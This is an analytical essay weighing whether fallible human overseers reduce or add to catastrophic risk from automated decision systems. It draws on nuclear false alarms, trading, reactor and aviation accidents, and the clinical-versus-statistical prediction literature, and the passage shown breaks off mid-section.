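# Whether human fallibility and oversight reduce catastrophic risk from automated decision systems

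## The question and its terms

Satellites and radars watch for missile launches, software turns their readings into warnings, and an officer has to decide whether a warning is real. In the United States, according to a U.S. Space Force directive (2022), the units that run the sensors report to missile warning centres and to the command centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, and these centres pass their assessment to the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* estimates that warning officers and their seniors have only a few minutes to assess an alarm, and that a president would then have perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

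On 3 and 6 June 1980, American command centres received false warnings of a missile attack. A declassified document in the National Security Archive traces both alarms to a minicomputer that carried data from NORAD's main computer to the other command centres. People in the command centres recognised the alarms as false within two or three minutes because neither the sensors nor the main computer had registered an attack.

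An officer in that position can pass on a false alarm or dismiss a real one, so it is unclear how much safety the officer adds. The question is whether fallible people make irreversible harm less likely, because they hesitate, disagree and check, or more likely, because they make their own errors and trust the machine too much. Much the same question arises where software trades shares, flies aircraft, reads medical scans or acts on computer networks.

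### Systems, errors and checks

An *automated decision system* is software that selects an action, or recommends one that people usually follow. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses a similarly wide definition, "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies this to everything from fixed rules to generative AI, including a program that only gives an officer a score, but excludes software that does plain arithmetic or applies an age limit written in law. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has, in effect, left the decision to the machine. This is why the definition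 here includes systems that only recommend.

*Catastrophe* means harm that those affected can neither undo nor absorb. Each use of the word should specify a scale, because a trading error can destroy one firm while the rest of the market survives, a fault in an aircraft type can kill hundreds of people, and a nuclear exchange would harm whole societies. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the alarms of June 1980.

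*Fallibility* is a decision-maker's tendency to accept some bad actions (*false acceptance*) and reject some good ones (*false rejection*). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads financial documents, proposes counting both kinds of error. Its scheme records whether a reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output, or passed an unclear case to somebody else. If only corrections counted, a reviewer who changed every output would score well despite spoiling all the correct ones. *Human error probability* is the share of opportunities on which a person gets a given task wrong. An officer who misjudges 4 of 200 drill alarms has a human error probability of 2% on that task, under the conditions of the drill.

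Adding a second check helps less when both checks tend to fail together. *Dependence* is the degree to which one check's failure makes the next check more likely to fail. If the command centres in 1980 could have consulted only the faulty minicomputer, a second officer at a second screen would have seen the same phantom missiles. It helped that they had a source of evidence the fault had not affected. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms in American, Soviet or Russian warning systems, and in three of them the decision not to respond came when space-based sensors failed to confirm an attack.

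Several related terms describe how failures spread:

- *Common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards or systems for one shared reason, such as a power cut that stops both a machine and its alarm.
- *Monoculture* means that many decisions rest on the same or similar systems, so that one flaw affects them all. Lenders who all buy the same scoring model are an example.
- *Automation bias* is a person's tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence, or to miss what the system failed to flag. It makes the human check dependent on the machine it is supposed to check.
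- *Tight coupling* is a design in which one step triggers the next so fast that nobody can intervene.

Missile warning has to be fast, but it has left some time for people to check an alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how this worked in the 1980s. When a launch appeared on the system, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world before telling the other command posts whether North America was under threat. A launch system connected directly to the minicomputer would have skipped this check.

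### Where the person stands

*Human oversight* is a person's power to approve, monitor, stop or reverse what an automated system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call oversight effective if it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that overseers can introduce errors, and that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A claim that an overseer reduces harm therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that they hold this power.

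*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the three usual terms for a person's role in an automated decision system. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and intervenes in exceptional cases. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, gives the example of a pilot in the loop, who uses an AI system to identify a target and then authorises each stage of the engagement. It notes that a person over the loop may be less able to intervene, or may have less information on which to do so.

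These placements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An absent or undecided reviewer stops an action that needs approval but lets through one that proceeds unless somebody objects. A person over the loop learns about an error after it has taken effect, which is soon enough for a recurring fault that does little harm each time but too late for a single irreversible error. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, as when a designer notices over many cases that a model's performance has drifted and retrains it.

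### How often a system errs, and how badly

A system's error rate does not measure how severe its worst error could be. A spam filter may misplace one message in a hundred for years without hurting anybody, while a warning system that raises a single false alarm in a decade could contribute to a war. The Canadian directive therefore grades systems by the consequences of their decisions, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". At the two highest of its four levels, a human must make the final decision.

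Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put frequency and severity into one formula. Multiplied by the number of decisions, it reads:

**expected loss = N × P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

Here N is the number of decisions and P(F) is the probability that the system fails on any one of them. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when harm occurs. If there is no loss without harm, the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average size. If only failures cause harm, the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that the failure causes harm. Srivastava and Sah also assume that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. They concede that this may be false,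 for instance where heavy automation discourages testing.

Human oversight affects the third factor, the share of failures that cause harm. A reviewer, an override or a fast shutdown lowers that share, whereas an accurate model lowers P(F). Srivastava and Sah apply this to a lender that uses an AI system to judge 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each resulting harm costs $50,000 on average in fines, legal costs and lost reputation.

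| | Minimal human review | Human review of larger approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a month | 30 | 30 |
| Share of failures that get through | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful decisions a month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss a month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Review saves $1,050,000 a month, against an assumed cost of $100,000 for extra staff and slower processing. But the saving depends mostly on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures, which is not based on a measured catch rate, and Srivastava and Sah call the example "intentionally stylised". The assumption is also generous, because reviewers see only approvals above $10,000 but are credited with catching 85% of all failures. Each ten percentage points of catch rate are worth $150,000 a month here. Reviewers who caught half the failures would leave an expected loss of $750,000, and review would still cover its own cost at a catch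 rate of about 22%. So on these numbers, review would still be worthwhile with much less effective reviewers, but it would save much less.

The harder problem is that the formula counts only harm from the system's failures and leaves out any harm a reviewer causes. Real reviewers also see the 970 sound decisions each month and can wrongly overturn some of them. If they turned 21 of these, about 2%, into errors as costly as the machine's, they would cancel the whole saving, even while catching 85% of the machine's failures. A wrongly refused loan probably costs a lender less than a wrongly granted one, so the threshold may be higher, but the example doesn't include the number needed to calculate it.

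An average can also hide a rare, ruinous loss. Suppose the failures of the lender with minimal review no longer occur separately, and a shared fault instead spoils all 1,000 decisions in 3% of months and none in the others. The expected number of failures is still 30 a month, and the expected loss is still $1,275,000. But the lender now loses nothing in most months and $42.5 million about once in three years. With $20 million of capital, it could plan for the steadier losses but would not survive a $42.5 million one. Dependence between failures makes the worst month far worse without changing the average.

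Something close to this happened to Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. New software reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million, nearly all its capital, in the 45 minutes before people halted the code. The loss was a catastrophe for the firm, which another company later acquired.

### Four things that human fallibility does

In its plainest sense, human fallibility means that people cause errors. They misread displays, make mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, or correctly follow a bad one. They also write, configure and install the software, so removing the operator from a decision still leaves the errors of the people who built the system.

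Different people also make different errors. Two loan officers with different experience will often make mistakes on different files, and when they disagree, somebody has a reason to check again. Identical copies of a program given the same input don't disagree, so they give nobody that reason. The benefit of using several people depends on how independent they are. Two officers who trained together, look at the same screen and report to the same impatient manager may make mistakes on the same file.

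People may also hesitate or, at the extreme, refuse to act. A post in The New Atlantis about the United Nations' 2015 conference on autonomous weapons recalls the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's launch warning to be false. It argues that a military system that carried out its doctrine perfectly might remove the restraint that has so far kept a crisis from running out of control, namely human reluctance to end the world because a rulebook calls for it. The missile-warning profession, however, values speed. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a US Space Force profile of a missile-warning officer, describes a room where timelines shrink from minutes to seconds and "there is no room for hesitation". The reluctance that protects against a false alarm is dangerous in a real attack like the one in the profile, where delay would have left the people beneath the missiles without warning.

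Finally, institutions that expect people to be wrong build in delays, limits and appeals. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty such mechanisms. Ports once held ships for forty days because nobody could tell whether they carried disease. Stock exchanges halt trading at price levels set in advance, while markets are calm. Before a rocket launch, each station answers in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Carmakers must be able to recall what they have sold, and Swedish patients with a serious diagnosis can ask for a second opinion. None of these mechanisms needs an unusually wise person at the critical moment. The list illustrates an argument and does not sample all such mechanisms, so it cannot show how often they work. It also includes failures, such as the captain at Tenerife who did not listen to his co-pilot and the collapse of Credit Suisse with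 a supervisor in place.

### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what follows from them.

- One position would keep a person in the final decision, because human doubt and reluctance can stop an irreversible act that a machine would carry out.
- Another holds that people cause more failures than they prevent, so that well-tested automation with less human intervention is safer.
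- A third puts the weight on system design: whether an error becomes a catastrophe depends on speed, limits and barriers more than on whether a person or a machine made it.
- The last holds that mandatory human review gives false assurance, which *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", because the reviewer often lacks the practical capacity to judge independently.

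## The case for keeping a person in the final decision

Nobody can call back a nuclear missile after launch, and some governments have promised that people will keep control of the decision to launch. As US secretary of state, Antony Blinken said that artificial intelligence should not decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, quotes Blinken in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) but points out that whoever makes the decision relies on information that computers have already processed.

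Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, use the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to argue for human oversight. Programmers can give a warning system some rules, such as how many missiles a real attack would involve, but they can't anticipate every situation, and software trained in one environment may fail in another. A person can use knowledge from outside the system, such as what an enemy would gain by attacking that night, and can also doubt the instrument and decline to act on its warning. Unal and colleagues grant that people are fallible too, so they want oversight to cover both the person and the machine.

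Warnings of missile attack have rarely been true, which strengthens the case for keeping a person in the final decision. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls that American command posts held to assess unusual readings. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine calls and 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. On four occasions officers held a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. They have never held the highest-level conference, which includes the president. None of the four alarms was an attack, and a machine with authority to launch would have had to dismiss all four correctly.

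One of the four conferences began in March 1980, when the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands and one missile's projected track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The officers resolved the question by waiting for more data, which they could do only because nothing had committed them to a response.

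### September 1983

Among false alarms, supporters of human control most often cite the one on the night of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for Soviet early-warning satellites. Podvig (2025) describes the events in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The satellite system, Oko, had formally entered service the previous December, and its computer assessed the data automatically. That night it reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, enough for a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They also had access to the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, told the next command centre that he believed the alarm was false.

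Unal and colleagues, who rely mainly on interviews with Petrov, add details that make his choice look harder. The computer had registered five launches, and readings from other satellites matched the first. The console also gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious because the system should not have been able to give that rating in that night's conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and no radar had corroborated the launches. He thought it unlikely that the United States would attack from a single base or with so few missiles, and he had a gut feeling that it would not attack out of the blue. He later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50.

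The satellite had detected sunlight. PBS explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much light as possible towards the sensors. This may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating.

Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the computer. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning Oko's programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and he knew the system well. Unal and colleagues add that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks and was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert who knew him, thought Petrov's training had not conditioned him to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final. His case supports the claim that a person can catch what a machine misses, but it is weaker evidence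 of what the colleague would have done.

His reasoning would also have worked less well if the false alarm had shown more missiles. He doubted the warning of five because he expected a real attack to involve far more. PBS suggests that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake.

Accounts differ on how much power Petrov had. PBS and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, both report that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But Petrov told the journalist David Hoffman, whom Unal and colleagues quote, that the alert had reached the general staff automatically before he could judge it. Podvig also thinks it went all the way up the chain of command. In that version, Petrov sent a second message to correct the alert rather than blocking it, and the effect of that message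 depended on his superiors' willingness to listen.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had already had a false alarm that did look like a full-scale attack. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning display. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded defense secretary Harold Brown's account to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. NORAD's staff could not immediately see that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a real one. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches. They also noticed that the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200.

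Brown reported that a threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. He praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". His timeline is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive account, which states that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If that account is right, some of the people whose judgment Brown praised believed the false display for longer than he told the president. Brown also had a stake in defending the system because his own department ran it.

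A story that Brzezinski told Robert Gates, a former White House official, is more troubling for the case for human control. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes it from Gates's memoir. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

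The Archive's account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls fits June better, since the June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time and the November one, according to PBS, began shortly before 9 a.m. On either date, a senior adviser believed the warning until data from separate sensors changed his mind.

The alarms of June 1980 show how people behaved when the display was plainly absurd. A faulty minicomputer was replacing some of the zeros with twos in the missile counts that NORAD sent to the other command centres. Podvig's 2023 article combines several official accounts, which disagree in places, into a timeline for 3 June.

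| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first conference |
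| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. Air Force personnel told Senators Hart and Goldwater that there were other clues to the error besides the lack of sensor readings. The numbers followed no logical pattern, and different centres were seeing different figures. The senators concluded that the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and that the country had not come close to nuclear war.

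Podvig finds the same half hour less reassuring. The officers could see sensor data showing that nothing was happening, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers. He sees no reason for the first conference, let alone the second. Hart and Goldwater explain the second as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this far too generous, since a threat assessment conference sets further military preparations in motion. He suspects that a checklist option to distrust the system would have helped.

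On 6 June, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault when the false attack warning reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept them on alert for thirteen minutes after the others ended their conference.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that Strategic Air Command took precautions such as starting engines even on ambiguous data, so that an attack would not destroy its bombers on the ground. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, and nobody took a step that could not be undone, so in that sense the human safeguards held. But individual officers doubted the warning within minutes, and it took them half an hour to end the alert.

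SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June 1980, it corrected the instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors. A person was already in the loop before this change, but was not required to make the comparison that would have exposed the error.

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, proposed telling the public that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. The National Security Archive contrasts this assurance with the view of Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, who argued that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Everyone involved in June 1980 was judging an implausible attack in peacetime, so their success does not show how they would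 have judged a plausible one in a crisis.

### When people refuse, and when they obey

The clearest case of people declining to follow a machine's order comes from the Soviet Union. In the mid-1970s, Podvig reports, a technical malfunction automatically sent the roughly thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, but all the others recognised the order as an error and did not follow the standard procedure. An automated chain of command would presumably have raised the alert everywhere.

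How much safety widespread refusal provides depends on what a single unit can do by obeying. Suppose that each of thirty centres has a one-in-thirty chance of obeying a false order and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one obeys is then about 64%. If the order is to go on alert, one division is readied unnecessarily, but if it is to launch and there is no other barrier, the result could be nuclear war. Widespread refusal is therefore a strong safeguard where an action needs many people to cooperate, and a much weaker one where a single unit can do irreversible harm. It would also have been harmful if the order had been genuine, since only one division would have been ready.

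People can also hold back when a warning is accurate but an immediate response would make matters worse. In November 1983 Soviet forces raised their alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the change. According to Unal and colleagues, his commander asked whether American forces should do the same, and Perroots advised against it because he lacked sufficient evidence. The exercise ended without a confrontation. A system programmed to match each increase in Soviet readiness would have raised the American alert. Historians still dispute whether Soviet leaders expected an attack, so it is unclear how much danger Perroots averted.

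But people who make the final decision can also go ahead with a terrible mistake. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace. Unal and colleagues describe how Soviet ground controllers confused it with an American reconnaissance aircraft. Gennadi Osipovich, the fighter pilot who followed it, reported flashing lights, which did not fit that identification. The controllers had the authority to stop the attack, but they did not reconsider. They ordered him to fire, and all 269 people on board died.

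People caused some of the false alarms, too. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East was demonstrating the system to a senior party official. According to Podvig, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The commander caused this alarm and other people stopped it, so the record is evidence both for and against human involvement.

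### Podvig's reply

Podvig praises Petrov's judgment but doubts that it averted a war. A warning from Serpukhov-15 went to the early-warning army, then the Air Defence Forces, then the General Staff. He has found no evidence that any higher centre was preparing to treat the alarm as real, and he thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov.

His second argument is that Soviet procedure did not allow a launch at that point anyway. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The political leadership first had to authorise a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after that, the leadership could decide not to respond. At worst, the 1983 alarm would therefore have led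 to a preliminary command.

The Soviet Union could wait because it had planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, planners assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Geography was another reason not to pursue a faster response, because Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. Adding satellites did not change this significantly.

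Unal and colleagues see far more danger. They describe both arsenals as close to hair-trigger alert and argue that the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. But they largely agree with Podvig on the value of the Soviet posture. They too think the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, and that a launch-on-warning policy would have shortened or removed the 8 to 15 minutes available for checks.

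His argument from procedure has better support than his claim that somebody else would have caught the error. He acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. His claim that somebody would have caught the error is therefore a guess about how particular officers would have behaved. The argument from procedure does not depend on that guess, but it assumes that leaders under extreme pressure would have followed the procedure.

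On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, Norway, towards the North Pole, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. According to PBS, the flight resembled that of an American missile meant to blind Russian radars, and Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale nuclear attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to military leaders.

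Podvig disputes this account. No disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The most likely cause of the alarm was an administrative failure, since Norway had announced the launch but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Even if Yeltsin did use the briefcase, he and the military leaders could have issued only the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so. The incident therefore offers little support for the idea that one person's restraint prevented a war.

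Podvig still calls it vital to keep humans in the loop and warns only against overestimating their role. The Soviet posture relied on people at several levels. In the 1980s Soviet planners discussed a mode that might have made retaliation automatic after a decapitating strike, but the idea lacked support among the leadership, and Podvig reports that the system never operated that way. The posture added time, and explosions on the ground are much better evidence of an attack than a satellite reading.

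A government can also stop waiting for a confirmed nuclear explosion before it retaliates. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig is unsure whether practice has changed, but he has no doubt that a move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. Kimball writes that American and Russian leaders can still choose to retaliate before they have confirmed a nuclear explosion on their territory. If they relied on that option, an officer in Petrov's position would have less time than Petrov had, and the officer's judgment would matter more.

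### Doubt and reliable machines

Podvig also observes that operators doubted the warnings because the warning systems were unreliable. Soviet crews knew about the malfunctions and tended to treat ambiguous signals as likely false alarms. Petrov knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. This complicates the case for human control, because the doubt that protected people came partly from bad equipment, which engineers are trying to improve.

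Even if engineers greatly reduce a warning system's false alarms, most of its alarms may still be false. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year and that the system would certainly detect one. If it also produces ten false alarms a year, an alarm is 10,000 times as likely to be false as true. If engineers reduce the false alarms to one every hundred years, an alarm is still ten times as likely to be false as true. But most officers would then spend a whole career without seeing a false alarm, so experience would not teach them to doubt an alarm, even though they would have good reason to.

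AI could make this worse by producing errors that look more convincing. In a 2023 article, Podvig asks readers to imagine that the display in 1980 had shown an assessment from a sophisticated algorithm instead of a set of numbers. An officer who called NORAD to check might have learned little if nobody there understood how the software had produced it. In June 1980, officers could tell that the numbers were false because they were inconsistent. The 1979 test scenario was coherent, so officers had to compare it with satellite and radar data to see that it was false. That comparison would be much less useful if the same software also interpreted those data.

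Too much doubt is also dangerous. If the chance of attack during a severe crisis rose to 1 in 10 a year, an alarm from the improved system would be ten times as likely to be true as false, and an officer who dismissed it out of habit would probably be wrong. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored.

Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might exploit such doubt. They asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first, since the officers had seemed confused even after they knew that the June data were false. Podvig replies that preparing for this could distort the officers' judgment. Operators who have learned that an enemy may send erroneous data before an attack have a reason to treat such data as a threat.

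## The case that people cause more failures than they prevent

The case for removing people from some decisions rests on counts of how often people and software make mistakes, and on accidents in which somebody overrode a working safeguard. Researchers can count these mistakes because most automated decision systems handle decisions that come up thousands of times. The comparison is harder in missile warning, where serious false alarms are rare and no American or Soviet officer has had to judge a real nuclear attack.

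### Judgement against a formula

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner on parole will offend again. A clinician weighs the information in their head, while a statistical method puts it through a formula fitted to past cases, such as a points score based on age and earlier convictions. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which both methods had predicted the same outcomes. The formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one.

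*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas and other fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were in 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

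Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer has a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Petrov's defenders say he had the same advantage, since he knew things about American strategy that the Soviet computer did not take into account.

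Reviewers tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right and a reviewer reverses 15 of its answers. If the reviewer picks those 15 no better than chance, they will correct about 3 errors and spoil 12 right answers, which leaves 71 correct. The reviewer improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversals are correct. In experiments, people have also abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed them.

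Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, attribute much of the weakness of human judgement to inconsistency. They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same policies independently. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, as if one had quoted $9,500 and the other $16,700. The book separates this scatter, which it calls noise, from bias, which is the average error:

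**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose underwriters are right on average but their errors have a standard deviation of $2,000, which gives a mean squared error of 4 million. A formula that is always $1,000 too low has no noise and a mean squared error of 1 million, so it does better despite its bias.

Averaging several underwriters' estimates would reduce the noise, though, if their errors are independent. The average of four would be as accurate as the formula here, and the average of nine would be more accurate. Averaging copies of the formula would not help, because every copy would be $1,000 too low. So this evidence favours a formula over one person much more clearly than over several people who work separately.

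The evidence also concerns average accuracy, which counts false acceptances and false rejections equally. A rule for chest pain could be right more often than doctors and still send home more patients who are having a heart attack. Before removing the doctor, a hospital would need to know how many errors of each kind the rule makes.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor.

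A few minutes later the operators shut off one of these pumps and cut back the flow from the other. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fill up with water, and its gauge showed the level rising. The reading was misleading because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank while the reactor as a whole was losing it. More than two hours passed before anybody stopped the leak, and about half the core melted. The accident was ruinous for the plant's owner, although most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

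The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have remained a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. In this report's terms, they committed a false rejection. But the commission also blamed their training, their procedures and the control room. A lamp on the panel went out when the control system signalled a valve to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2025) similarly attributes the meltdown to operator error and unclear signals on the panel.

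Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned about the danger, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The repeated mistake weakens the idea that different people make different errors. Two crews with similar training responded to a similar gauge in the same way, so a second operator with the same background might not have helped.

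### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges data between aircraft and chooses opposite manoeuvres for them. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS gave the command to climb, and the cargo plane's gave the command to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided less than a minute later, and all 71 people on board died.

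The controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to him. German investigators also found that the rules were not clear enough about whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, changed its rules so that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

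The rule makes sense because each TCAS unit had information about which way the other aircraft had been told to go, and the controller did not. But the controller's instruction might have worked if neither aircraft had carried TCAS, since the cargo plane would presumably have stayed level while the airliner descended below it. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. That supports giving one of them clear priority, and the case for choosing TCAS rests on its better information and faster reaction.

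### The Hawaii alert

People can also cause a false alarm when every machine is working. On 13 January 2018, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The drill's recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill", and the employee said he had thought the attack was real. He selected the live alert and clicked to confirm it.

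The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one. No sensor had reported a missile, so software that sent alerts only on sensor data would not have sent one. However, if such software had been connected to NORAD's faulty minicomputer in June 1980, it would have warned the public of an attack that did not exist. Hawaii's agency responded to its false alert by requiring two employees, instead of one, to send an alert.

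### Aircraft that recover themselves

The rule on TCAS still relies on pilots to carry out the command, but the US Air Force has gone further. According to DefenceTalk, its pilots flew F-16s into the ground in 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

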